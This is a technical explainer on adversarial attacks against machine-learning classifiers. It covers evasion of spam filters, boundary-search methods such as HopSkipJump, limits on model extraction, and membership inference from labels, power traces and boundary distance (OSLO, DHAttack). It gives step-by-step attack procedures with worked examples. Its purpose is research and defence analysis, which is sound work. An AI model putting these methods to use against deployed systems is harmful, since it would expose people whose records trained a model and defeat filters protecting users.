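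### Membership inferred from a chip's power use

*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, October 2026) describes an attack that does not use the model's answers. It targets small devices that run a model on their own chip, such as some wearable and medical sensors. The attacker feeds a candidate record into the device and measures how much power the chip draws while it computes.

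The attacker needs a lot of preparation and access:

- physical access to the device, and an identical second one
- the model's architecture
- the correct label of the candidate record
- data similar to the training data, but not the training data themselves.

The attacker uses the similar data to train four shadow models, which imitate the target, and runs them on the second device to collect 16,000 power traces. Because the attacker knows which pictures each shadow model trained on, they can label each trace as member or non-member. They then use the labelled traces to train a classifier that recognises members from power alone. Sanjaya and Mishra measured each input five times and averaged the traces. The differences that revealed membership were concentrated near the end of the computation, where the chip compares the class scores and picks the highest.

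The experiments used two microcontrollers running models trained on 2,000 small images each. The best attack had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.945 for an attacker who sees all the model's confidences and 0.896 for one who sees only hard labels. When limited to wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of non-members, the attack found 20 percent of members (images in the training set). On handwritten digits, with the same chip and type of network, it found 1.4 percent, barely better than guessing.

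The best result came from a badly overfitted model, which classified 93.9 percent of its training pictures correctly but only 19 percent of new ones. Anyone who could see the labels it predicted could guess that the correctly classified pictures were the members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that guess would be right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified pictures, the AUC fell to 0.685. Power use therefore reveals something about membership beyond whether the model was right, but much less than the best result suggests. Larger training sets also weakened the attack. For the digits, the AUC fell from 0.79 with 200 training pictures to 0.57 with 5,000.

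The 2011 Berkeley definition covers this attack, since it allows "other techniques" besides probing for discovering information about training data. The 2010 definition doesn't, because the attacker exploits no misclassification. NIST's notion of query access fits only partly, as the attacker submits inputs but needs no predictions in return. The device's maker therefore couldn't stop the attack by hiding the model's answers, but could stop it by keeping strangers away from the hardware or by using a model that does not overfit.

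### Attacks without suspicious queries

A spammer can prepare an evasion attack without querying the company's filter. The spammer trains a substitute filter on public email, rewords the spam until the substitute accepts it, and then sends it to the company. This works when both filters have similar weaknesses. For example, researchers computed a noise pattern on one pathology model and used it successfully against others.

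The 2010 Berkeley definition does not require probing, so it includes this attack. Definitions that restrict exploratory attacks to gathering information exclude it, because the spammer has learned nothing about the company's filter beyond whether the spam got through. The distinction matters for defence because limiting queries or watching for probes does not stop an attacker whose first message to the filter is the finished spam. The company would have to make the filter harder to fool.

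Copying can be just as hard to recognise. Suppose another business pays to run its email through the filter, keeps every verdict for a year, and trains its own filter on the results. It sends only genuine email, and the filter may label all of it correctly. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that predicted labels alone are sometimes enough to produce a nearly identical copy. The 2010 definition requires a misclassification, so it excludes this case. The information-gathering definitions include it, and so does the working definition, but only if it is an attack. That depends on the contract and the customer's intent, neither of which is visible in the queries.

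Oliynyk and colleagues divide defences against copying into those that detect it and those that try to prevent it. A detector that looks for strange inputs would find none in this case. It could count queries instead, but the filter's best customers also send many queries. The owner's most useful protection may be a contract that forbids customers to train a competing filter on the results, because it would apply whether or not heavy use counts as an exploratory attack.

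## What a misclassification reveals

The claim that misclassification exposes sensitive information fails as a definition, but there is a reasonable argument for a weaker version of it:

1. Every answer to an input of the attacker's choosing is information about the model.
2. An adversarial sample marks a place beyond the decision boundary.
3. The boundary depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the training data.
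4. Adversarial samples therefore reveal something about both.

Most of this is right, but it supports less than it seems to.

### Testing each step

An answer gives the attacker information only if the attacker was not already certain of it. Information theory measures this information in bits. An answer that the attacker thought had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If "spam" and "legitimate" seem equally likely, either answer carries 1 bit. If the attacker is already 90 percent sure of "spam", that answer carries 0.15 bits, and the query yields 0.47 bits on average over the two possible answers.

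What the information is about also matters. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which studies attacks on language models, defines the leak as the mutual information between an answer and what the attacker wants to know. This is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about what the attacker wants to know. For example, an answer from a hospital's model could carry a full bit of information about the model's boundary but almost none about any patient.

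An attacker can tell that an adversarial sample is beyond the boundary because its label changed, whether or not the new label is an error. In the two-feature classifier with the boundary 3a + 4b = 10, moving (4, 2) to (2.776, 0.368) changes the label from positive to negative, so the boundary crosses the path between the two points and is at most 2.04 from (4, 2). The boundary's position is still very uncertain, because the lines a = 3 and b = 1 also pass between the two points.

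The boundary depends on the weights, although doubling them all leaves it in place. It depends more loosely on the training data. Suppose a hospital sets a cut-off for ejection fraction halfway between the average of its healthy patients and the average of its ill ones. Healthy values of 60, 62 and 64 and ill values of 30 and 34 have averages of 62 and 32, so the cut-off is 47. Healthy values of 50 and 74 and ill values of 20 and 44 give the same cut-off. Someone who finds the exact cut-off therefore can't tell which set of patients produced it, but if they already know every value in the first set except the 64, they can calculate that missing value.

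In most models the link is looser still, because the boundary also depends on chance. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) treats the boundary as the outcome of a random process that draws a training set and then applies a learning algorithm, which may itself be random. The answers depend on the training data only through the model, so by the data-processing inequality they can't carry more information about the data than about the model.

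Even the weights may not be enough to recover the data. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), researchers trained a small network on artificial points from a sphere, then tried to reconstruct the points from its weights. The reconstructions got worse the less the attacker knew beforehand about where the points lay. The last step of the argument therefore holds for the boundary, but for the training data it usually requires prior knowledge.

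If an overfitted model mislabels an unaltered record, that record probably wasn't in its training data. An attacker can use this to test for membership with a single query and no adversarial sample.

### Finding the boundary from labels

An attacker who has two inputs with different labels can find a boundary point between them by bisection, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Narrowing a gap G to at most η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, 2010). For inputs 10 units apart and a precision of 0.001, log₂(10,000) is about 13.3, so the attacker needs 14 queries.

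For the two-feature classifier, the attacker might start with (0, 0), which is negative, and (10, 0), which is positive. The first four queries go as follows.

| Query | Label | The boundary crosses between |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | positive | a = 0 and a = 5 |
| (2.5, 0) | negative | a = 2.5 and a = 5 |
| (3.75, 0) | positive | a = 2.5 and a = 3.75 |
| (3.125, 0) | negative | a = 3.125 and a = 3.75 |

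After 14 queries the gap is 10/2¹⁴, or about 0.0006, and it contains the true crossing at (10/3, 0). A second search, from (0, 0) to (0, 10), finds a crossing at (0, 2.5).

These two points are enough to recover the line. If the unknown boundary is ua + vb = c, the point (10/3, 0) gives u = 0.3c and (0, 2.5) gives v = 0.4c. Dividing by c gives 0.3a + 0.4b = 1, which is the same line as 3a + 4b = 10. Labels alone cannot determine c, which sets the scale of the weights, but if the model is a logistic regression, a single confidence value can. At (2, 1.5), the expression 0.3a + 0.4b − 1 equals 0.2, while a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a score of about 2, so c is 10.

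A linear classifier with d features has d weights and a constant. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the labels, so d unknowns remain, and each boundary point gives one equation. So d points are enough if none is redundant (three points on one straight line, for example, do not fix a plane). At 14 queries per point, a linear model with twelve features would take 168 queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* gives the same rate of growth, with the number of queries proportional to d log(1/ε) for a copy with error ε.

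Neural networks have curved boundaries, so a few points do not determine the whole. An attacker usually wants the boundary point nearest to a particular input, because it gives the smallest change that alters the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, search for it using only hard labels. For a picture of a ship, the search works like this:

1. Blend the picture with random noise until the model stops labelling it "ship".
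2. Bisect between the noisy picture and the original, stopping just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. From there, try about 100 tiny changes in random directions. Add up the directions that keep the wrong label and subtract those that bring back "ship". The result points roughly straight out from the boundary, away from the ships.
4. Take a larger step in that direction, halving it if the label returns to "ship". Then go back to step 2 with the new picture.

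Step 3 is easy to check on the two-feature classifier. At the boundary point (10/3, 0), a small move right or up gives "positive", while a small move left or down gives "negative". Adding the first two directions and subtracting the other two gives (2, 2), which is about 8 degrees from the true perpendicular, (3, 4). Averaging over many random directions would bring the estimate closer.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median change the method needed was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. These are straight-line distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and even 0.56 is less than 3/255 per pixel on average. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the medians at the same query counts were 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84. The search can get stuck at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall, so these figures are upper limits on the true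 distances.

An attacker learns much more from the nearest boundary point than from an arbitrary adversarial sample. From (4, 2), the nearest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4). The shift to it, (−1.2, −1.6), is parallel to the weights (3, 4), and the boundary runs through (2.8, 0.4) at right angles to that shift. The attacker can therefore work out the whole line from that one point, and could do the same for the boundary of a linear classifier with any number of features. In a deep network, the nearest point reveals only the local slope of the boundary, which may be quite different a short distance away.

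This is probably the best case for the claim that adversarial samples expose a model, although the attacker learns about the model from the queries used to find the sample. Sending the finished sample to the model reveals nothing more, because the attacker already knows what label it will get.

### How much one answer can carry

With K classes, there are at most Kⁿ possible sequences of n answers, so n answers can distinguish at most Kⁿ models. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten. A million arbitrary 32-bit weights contain 32 million bits, so an attacker needs at least 32 million / 3.32 ≈ 9.6 million ten-class answers to recover them, however they choose the queries. Bisection comes close to this limit. Dividing 10 units into intervals of 0.001 gives 10,000 possibilities, or 13.3 bits, and bisection picks one using 14 two-class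 answers.

The minimum number of queries is lower if the attacker already knows something about the weights, for example that the owner changed only the last layer of a public model, or if the service gives fuller answers. Ten confidences of 32 bits each can carry up to 320 bits, which reduces the minimum from 9.6 million queries to 100,000. Text replies can also carry more than labels, although they may leak far less than a long reply could hold. *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack on language models, uses 1.5 bits per query as its reference rate for heavy leakage.

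An attacker may not be able to reach these minimums. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), an auditor queries a model to check that it treats different groups fairly. The queries removed about 5.64 bits of uncertainty about which model the owner was using, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 50. But the paper also proves that recovering the model from such queries is computationally intractable. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports recovering working equivalents of neural networks from hard labels, but the attack remains resource-intensive for networks with many neurons.

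The limit does little to protect small pieces of information. Whether one patient's record was in the training data is a single yes-or-no fact, so a counting argument can't rule out learning it from one answer. An owner who caps each user at 1,000 queries may stop anyone from copying a large network's weights but still let them find out whether a particular patient's record was used in training.

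### Evading a filter without mapping it

The popular claim also suggests that someone who has fooled a model must have learned how it works. Early spam research gave this some support. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how a spammer could evade a linear filter by first working out its weights.

For numerical features, the method has the spammer start with one blocked message and one accepted message. The spammer changes the blocked message to match the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The spammer then bisects to get close to the boundary, moves that feature by one unit, and measures how far each of the other features must change to flip the label again. These distances give the features' relative weights.

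In the end, the spammer changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If changes to a and b cost the same in the two-feature classifier, that feature is b, because starting from (4, 2), b alone must be lowered by 2.5, compared with 3.33 for a alone.

Many spam filters record only whether each word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's label is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But they also found an efficient way to evade these filters. The spammer starts with a legitimate email and repeatedly makes it more like the intended spam, either by undoing one difference between the two or by replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the message. If all word changes count equally, the final message differs from the intended spam by at most twice the minimum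 number of changes needed to evade the filter.

They tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. When the spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words, evading one of the filters took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries. The number of changes was typically 14 percent above the minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the attack never got started, about one in six against that type of filter.

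Each answer gives the spammer one bit, so 261,000 queries give less than one bit for each of the filter's features. The spammer therefore can't have learned the whole filter, though the answers might give a rough idea of the words on the list.

Nelson and colleagues developed the methods mentioned earlier for searching convex regions without reconstructing the boundary. Suppose the blocked messages form a convex region, and the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each feature. The messages within C of the original spam form a diamond around it. Each corner changes one feature by C, up or down, so d features give 2d corners.

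The spammer queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity means it blocks everything inside the diamond, so evasion must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, the spammer has a message that gets through at cost C. The spammer then bisects on C.

Starting from (4, 2) with C = 3, the corners are (1, 2), (7, 2), (4, 5) and (4, −1). Only (4, −1) gets through, so the minimum cost is at most 3. With C = 2, the filter blocks all four corners, so the minimum is above 2. Further halving converges on 2.5, where (4, −0.5) lies on the boundary. The spammer now has an almost optimal message but doesn't know the slope of the line. A filter with the boundary a + 4b = 2 would have given the same answers to all these queries.

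The diamond search saves more queries as the number of features, d, grows. Reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries in d, while the diamond search takes at most 2d for each halving of the gap. This advantage depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance, finding a near-minimal change can also take exponentially many queries.

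The theory also lets the attacker query any point, but Huang and colleagues point out that a real spammer has to write an actual email with the desired features, which may be hard or impossible. However, real spammers rarely need the best possible message and can stop at any that is good enough.

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* seems to contradict Nelson and colleagues because it uses a different standard of success. Its attacker must find a way of shifting inputs that causes errors on a large enough share of them, while Nelson's spammer needs only one message to get through. Under the first standard, the paper calls approximate knowledge of the boundary a prerequisite for a successful attack, and proves that an attacker needs many queries when the boundary is hard to predict. Nelson's spammer learns one point on the boundary and a region that the filter blocks. Evasion by querying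 requires some local knowledge of this kind, but not knowledge of the whole boundary.

For some classifiers, a full map takes fairly little effort anyway. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that any classifier that can be learned efficiently can also be reverse engineered efficiently. Attackers may then recover the model before disguising their messages, especially if they have many different ones.

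### Successful samples and failed ones

An attacker can fool a model while learning almost nothing about it. This happens when the attacker builds the sample on substitute models, as with the noise pattern that misled several pathology models. The target returns one label per sample, and if the attacker was already 90 percent sure the sample would work, they gain only 0.15 bits of information when it does.

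A failure in the same situation would carry 3.3 bits of information because it would be unexpected. It would suggest that the target differs from the substitutes in some way that matters. The attacker can therefore learn more from a failed sample than from a successful one, though they usually learn little from either.

Failures are also useful during a search. In bisection, either label halves the gap. In the diamond search, only "blocked" answers can prove that no smaller change would evade the classifier. Boundary Attack, an earlier method, tries random changes to a misclassified picture and discards those that restore the correct label, while HopSkipJump uses them to estimate the direction of the boundary. After 1,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 network, the median change was 2.78 for Boundary Attack and 0.56 for HopSkipJump. The methods differ in other ways, but Chen and colleagues say that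 discarding these changes is one reason Boundary Attack is inefficient.

### Experiments that probe first and evade later

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the whole sequence of probing and evasion in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*. They used ten datasets, of which three concerned security: spam, network intrusions, and bots posing as human users. Their attacker knew the features and their ranges but not the type of model or its training data. After 1,000 probes, the attacker generated 2,000 attack samples by one of two strategies:

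- **Anchor points.** Explore around an input that the classifier labels legitimate, collect more such inputs, and create attack samples close to them or between them.
- **Reverse engineering.** Probe around the midpoints between inputs with opposite labels, train a linear copy of the classifier on the answers, and use the copy to check attack samples before sending them.

A high evasion rate doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker has learned the classifier well. Against linear classifiers, anchor points attacks evaded detection 97.7 percent of the time on average and reverse engineering attacks 91.2 percent, even though some of the copies of the classifiers were very poor.

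| Dataset | Anchor-point probes labelled legitimate | Accuracy of the copy | Evasion using the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qsar (chemical compounds) | 99% | 42% | 99% |
| KDD99 (network intrusions) | 91% | 55% | 93% |
| Digits (0 or 8) | 63% | 92% | 93% |
| Spambase (email) | 50% | 59% | 71% |

The accuracy figures measure how well the copy labelled the original dataset, which had two classes. The Qsar copy was wrong more often than right but still achieved 99 percent evasion. In a test on a Google prediction service, a spam copy with 48.1 percent accuracy achieved 100 percent evasion.

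The table suggests that an attacker needed hardly any knowledge to evade the Qsar classifier, because it labelled nearly everything in the explored region legitimate. Across all ten datasets, the evasion rate correlates at about 0.67 with the share of anchor-point probes labelled legitimate, but at only 0.21 with the accuracy of the copy. Ten datasets are too few to prove much, but a high evasion rate is poor evidence that an attacker has learned the model.

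The experiments are also weak evidence about misclassification. An attack counted as successful whenever the classifier labelled a generated point legitimate. The attacker didn't start from a real spam message or intrusion, and the experiments included no check that the generated points would do any harm, so some of the "legitimate" labels may have been reasonable.

Some classifiers were much harder to evade. Against a decision tree trained on the spam data, the anchor points attack succeeded 8 percent of the time and the reverse engineering attack 11 percent. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the tree relied on a few key features, which random probing tended to miss.

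Learning more about the boundary did benefit the attacker in one way, by making the attack samples more varied. In eight of the ten datasets, the defender's blacklisting of the first 2,000 attack samples and anything close to them stopped none of the next 2,000 reverse-engineered samples. Anchor points produced samples that were more alike and easier to block. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018), a shorter account of the work, describes the attacker's aim as learning the classifier only well enough to evade it.

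### The version of the claim that survives

An attacker can learn about a model from its answers to crafted queries, whether or not those answers are errors. Each answer that the attacker could not predict narrows down where the boundary can be, and answers are usually hardest to predict for inputs close to the boundary. Many adversarial samples lie close to the boundary, so searching for them can reveal a lot, but correctly labelled inputs just across it are equally useful. With enough answers, an attacker can recover a linear model's boundary completely. To learn about the training data as well, the attacker needs something to connect the boundary to particular records, such as a candidate record and some idea of how far from the boundary it would lie if the model had not trained on it.

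## Inferring training membership from distance to the boundary

An attacker who can locate a model's decision boundary can use membership inference to connect it to the training data. The attacker starts with a candidate record, such as a patient's test results, and tries to determine only whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a drug-response model trained on cancer patients, where membership would reveal that a person had cancer.

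Overfitted models tend to place their training records farther from the decision boundary than other records. An attacker can therefore turn a record into an adversarial sample, measure how much it had to change, and treat a large change as a sign that the record was in the training data.

### A baseline that needs one query

The simplest attack uses no adversarial sample. The attacker sends the unaltered record, calls it a member if the model labels it correctly, and calls it a non-member otherwise. Suppose half the candidate records are members. The attacker is right about members as often as the model is right about its training data, and right about non-members as often as the model is wrong about new data. The attack's accuracy is the average of the two:

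[training accuracy + (1 − test accuracy)] / 2 = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a model correctly classifies all of its training pictures and 75.6 percent of new ones, the baseline guesses membership correctly 62.2 percent of the time. If the two accuracies are equal, the baseline does no better than a coin toss. A more elaborate attack has to beat the baseline to show that it extracts more than whether the model classified a picture correctly.

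In the same example, the baseline flags every member but also 75.6 percent of non-members, so a flag is weak evidence of membership. This problem can't be seen from accuracy alone. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first flags 600 members and 400 non-members, and the second flags 200 members and no non-members. Both classify 1,200 of the 2,000 records correctly, but only the second attack's flags are reliable evidence of membership.

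The attacks also differ in precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, which is 60 percent for the first attack and 100 percent for the second. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attack flags, which is 60 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second. Precision depends on the share of candidates that are members, which is often far below half outside experiments.

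Most attacks have a threshold that the attacker can tighten to flag fewer records. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, and compare true-positive rates, the share of members correctly flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, and random guessing would find 0.1 percent of the members. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) leave accuracy and AUC out of *OSLO* because these averages can look good for an attack that never identifies anyone reliably.

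### Measuring the smallest change that flips the label

Two teams independently showed that an attacker who sees only hard labels can do better than the baseline. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for pictures:

1. Send the picture to the model. In Choquette-Choo's version, a picture that the model already mislabels has a boundary distance of 0.
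2. Otherwise, use a boundary search such as HopSkipJump to find the most similar picture that gets a different label.
3. Measure the straight-line distance between the two pictures.
4. Call the original a member if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The teams set the threshold differently. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a shadow model on similar data and measured distances to the boundary for its known members and non-members. They then found the threshold that best separated the two groups and used it on the target model.

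Li and Zhang wanted an attack that needs no data similar to the training data. They generated 100 images of random pixels, which the target model had almost certainly never seen, and measured how far each one had to move before its label changed. A wide range of thresholds taken from these distances worked about equally well. But at 2,500 queries per image, measuring all 100 takes 250,000 queries.

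On one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 model, Li and Zhang found an average distance from the boundary of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. They also checked the pattern without the search, using random noise to estimate a distance within which the label is very unlikely to change. This distance was larger on average for members in 23 of the 24 models tested, although the difference was tiny in several.

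Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared attacks on several standard datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Training data | Baseline | Confidence scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 83.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.2 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 67.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
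| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

For the two image datasets, the last column gives results from the boundary search. For the others, the attacker sent the model up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each record and counted how many it still labeled correctly. The model labels more of the copies correctly when the record is far from the boundary, so the count is a rough measure of distance.

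Labels worked about as well as confidence scores in most of these tests, but the benefit of measuring distance varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-100 it added 4.5 points to the baseline, which was already high because the model's accuracy was 67 points lower on new pictures than on its training pictures. It added 20 points on Purchase and nothing on Adult. The experiments followed earlier work in using small training sets, which encourage overfitting. They show that hiding confidence scores doesn't protect a vulnerable model, but they are weaker evidence of how many models are vulnerable.

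On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 pictures, the boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match both the best confidence-based attack and an attacker who had the weights. That cost about 25 cents per record at one commercial service's prices. With fewer than 300 queries, counting how many noisy copies kept their label worked better than searching for the nearest boundary point, because the search hadn't yet got close to it. Li and Zhang's results also levelled off after about 2,500 queries.

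Reducing the gap between training and test accuracy doesn't always reduce leakage. Developers often train on shifted copies of each picture so that the model learns to ignore small movements. In one of Choquette-Choo's experiments, shifts of up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7 to 58.7 percent and made the boundary attack less accurate. But an attack that queried shifted copies of the candidate became more accurate, because the model had trained on those copies too.

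### Why MemGuard did not stop these attacks

MemGuard, a defence published in 2019 by Jia and colleagues, alters the confidence scores that a service returns so that members and non-members look alike. It never changes which class has the highest score, so customers get the same labels as before.

Masking confidence scores fails because it does not move the boundary. If the owner of the two-feature classifier reported a confidence of 0.6 for every positive input, an attacker could still tell (4, 2) from (2, 1.5) by measuring their distances to the boundary.

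Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a version of MemGuard that could change the scores in any way that preserved the labels. On Purchase, it reduced the confidence-based attack's accuracy from 86.1 percent to 50.0 percent, no better than guessing. The label-only attack stayed at 87.4 percent.

MemGuard had seemed effective because its developers tested it with attacks tuned on undefended shadow models. These attacks relied on high confidence scores, which the defended model no longer reported. An attacker who knew about the defence would have ignored the scores. Even the baseline, which uses one query, was right 67.1 percent of the time on Purchase. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend treating any confidence-based attack that performs well below the baseline as a warning that the defence masks confidence scores without stopping the leak. To stop it, the owner has to change the labels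 or what the model learns, for example by training with differential privacy.

### Why one threshold for all records fails

Some records lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Suppose a clear picture of a ship has a boundary distance of 1.0 if the model did not train on it and 1.3 if it did. For a blurry picture, the distances are 0.1 and 0.4. An attack that classifies records as members when their distance exceeds 0.7 will always classify the clear picture as a member and the blurry one as a non-member, even though training adds 0.3 to both distances.

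Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the easiest non-members remain above it. When Peng and colleagues set the threshold of a HopSkipJump attack so high that it flagged only 4.4 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures as members, 39 percent of those flagged were still non-members. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in Choquette-Choo's boundary attack. Against one CIFAR-10 network, the attack had a respectable AUC of 0.725, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent it found only 0.19 percent of members, while guessing would find 0.1 percent.

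Later attacks estimate how a model would behave on each record if it had not trained on that record, and then check whether the target model behaves differently.

### OSLO: a sample that should fool the model

OSLO, short for "one-shot label-only", sends the target a single altered picture. The attacker does almost all the work beforehand:

1. Train several models of different designs on similar pictures, leaving out the candidate. Use some as source models, which guide the alterations, and the others as validation models, which test them.
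2. Alter the candidate in small steps that make the source models more likely to mislabel it.
3. After each step, check how confident a validation model still is in the correct label. Stop when that confidence falls below a chosen level.
4. Send the altered picture to the target. If the target still labels it correctly, call the original a member.

The attacker alters a picture just enough that a model not trained on the original would misclassify it. If the target model still classifies the altered picture correctly, it was probably trained on the original. The attacker learns little from a misclassification, because the target also misclassifies altered versions of many pictures it was trained on.

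The stopping level in step 3 controls how cautious the attack is. A lower level makes the alterations stronger, so fewer pictures withstand them, but a larger share of those that do are members. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues reached a precision of 96.2 percent with one query per picture. The best earlier label-only attack reached at most 71.4 percent with about 6,000 queries, counting only settings that found more than 1 percent of members.

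At that precision, OSLO found about 5 percent of the members. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so OSLO flagged roughly 50 members and two non-members. With only two errors, the exact precision is uncertain, but the lead over earlier attacks is too large to be luck. On CIFAR-100, where overfitting is usually worse, OSLO found 44.7 percent of members at 92 percent precision.

Tailoring the alteration to each picture accounts for much of this success. When Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and allowed every CIFAR-10 picture the same maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, the attack flagged 20.1 percent of members and 13 percent of non-members, a precision of about 61 percent. When they doubled the permitted change, the attack flagged far fewer pictures and its precision hardly improved.

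### DHAttack: distance toward a white image

Li and colleagues also compare each picture with itself, but their method, DHAttack, measures a distance instead of testing one altered sample. It moves every picture toward the same fixed image, usually completely white, and records when the label changes, rather than searching for the nearest boundary point.

If x is the candidate and w the white image, the path has K equal steps, and the picture at step i is

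xᵢ = x + (i/K)(w − x)

With K = 30, each step moves the picture one-thirtieth of the way to white. The distance d is the last step before the model stops giving the correct label. A white image works because it is unlike ordinary photographs, so nearly every picture crosses the boundary on the way. A black image worked about as well.

The distance to the boundary along the walk toward white is usually much longer than the shortest distance, but the attacker can still use it if they measure it the same way on every model. It also takes fewer queries to measure. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, HopSkipJump estimated a distance of 0.57 for a non-member and 0.43 for a member after 500 queries, wrongly placing the member closer to the boundary. The estimates changed to 0.11 and 0.49 only after 1,000 queries. The walk toward white gave stable distances for the same two pictures within 30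 queries. Bisection would need even fewer, but the attacker checks every step because a path through a complicated boundary may cross it several times.

Next, the attacker measures the same distance on shadow models that did not train on the candidate. Li and colleagues used 256 of them. The results have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they vary. The membership score is

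score = Φ((d − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell-shaped normal distribution that lies below a value. A score of 0.5 means that the target behaves like an average model that never saw the picture. A score near 1 means that the label survived unusually long.

Suppose one picture's label changes after an average of 12 steps on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 3, and after 18 steps on the target. Its score is Φ((18 − 12)/3) = Φ(2), or 0.977. Another picture's label changes after an average of 24 steps on the shadow models, also with a standard deviation of 3, and after 24 steps on the target. Its score is Φ(0) = 0.5. A single threshold for all distances would rate the second picture as more likely to be a member, whereas DHAttack rates the first as more likely.

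The example also shows that the method can miss members when the false-positive rate must be low. If the bell curve fitted perfectly, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would require a distance 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. For the first picture that is 21.3, so the attacker needs 22 steps. For the second it is 33.3, but the path has only 30 steps, so the attacker could not flag that picture at this rate even if it were a member. In practice the fit is approximate, and Li and colleagues choose the cut-off by testing a shadow model or random images.

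On three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, DHAttack found 1.56, 2.58 and 2.93 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, using 30 to 50 queries per picture. The rivals that Li and colleagues tested found at most 0.34 percent. On one of the networks, DHAttack needed only 5 to 30 queries to find over ten times as many members as any rival. But the AUC hardly changed, and on one network a rival had the higher AUC, at 0.730 against 0.719. Almost all of the improvement is in the small group of pictures that the attacker can identify with confidence, and DHAttack still misses at least 97 percent of members at this false-positive rate.

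The DHAttack tests did not include OSLO, and the two papers used different networks and training sets, so their results don't show which attack is better. DHAttack also had little advantage on data other than images. On newsgroup posts, it found 0.33 percent of members, while the best competing attack found 0.32 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that such data have no good equivalent of a white image, since each feature records something like the presence of a word and can't change gradually.

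### Hidden costs and newer shortcuts

Query counts per record leave out the setup that the newer attacks require. For its CIFAR tests, OSLO needed 25,000 pictures like the target's training data and a collection of trained models. DHAttack needed 20,000 similar pictures and 256 shadow models. Before training those models, the attacker sent all 20,000 pictures to the target and replaced their labels with the target's answers, so that the shadow models would have boundaries similar to the target's.

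Including this preparation, testing one picture with DHAttack takes 20,030 queries, compared with about 2,500 for the older boundary attack. DHAttack needs fewer queries in total only when the attacker tests at least nine pictures. An attacker can skip the relabelling, but doing so reduced the share of members found from 1.56 to 1.38 percent in one test. Using one shadow model instead of 256 reduced the share to 0.32 percent. With pictures from a different source, the attack found 0.86 percent of members.

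Getting similar data may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. To attack the Ehime heart model in this way, someone would need thousands of records, each with the same twelve inputs and an ultrasound result. Another hospital might have them, but a member of the public would not.

Newer membership inference attacks need less computation. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small number of models to imitate the target closely, and reports better results than leading membership attacks with less than 5 percent of the computation. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) studies attackers who can't train any extra models, but assumes they can see the target's confidence or its error on each record.

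Another approach is to copy the target once and measure distances on the copy. Li and Zhang had tried something similar in 2020. They trained a shadow model on the target's labels and found that its confidence scores separated the target's members from non-members. The shadow model had trained on neither, but the labels it learned from contained information about the target's training data. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the baseline.

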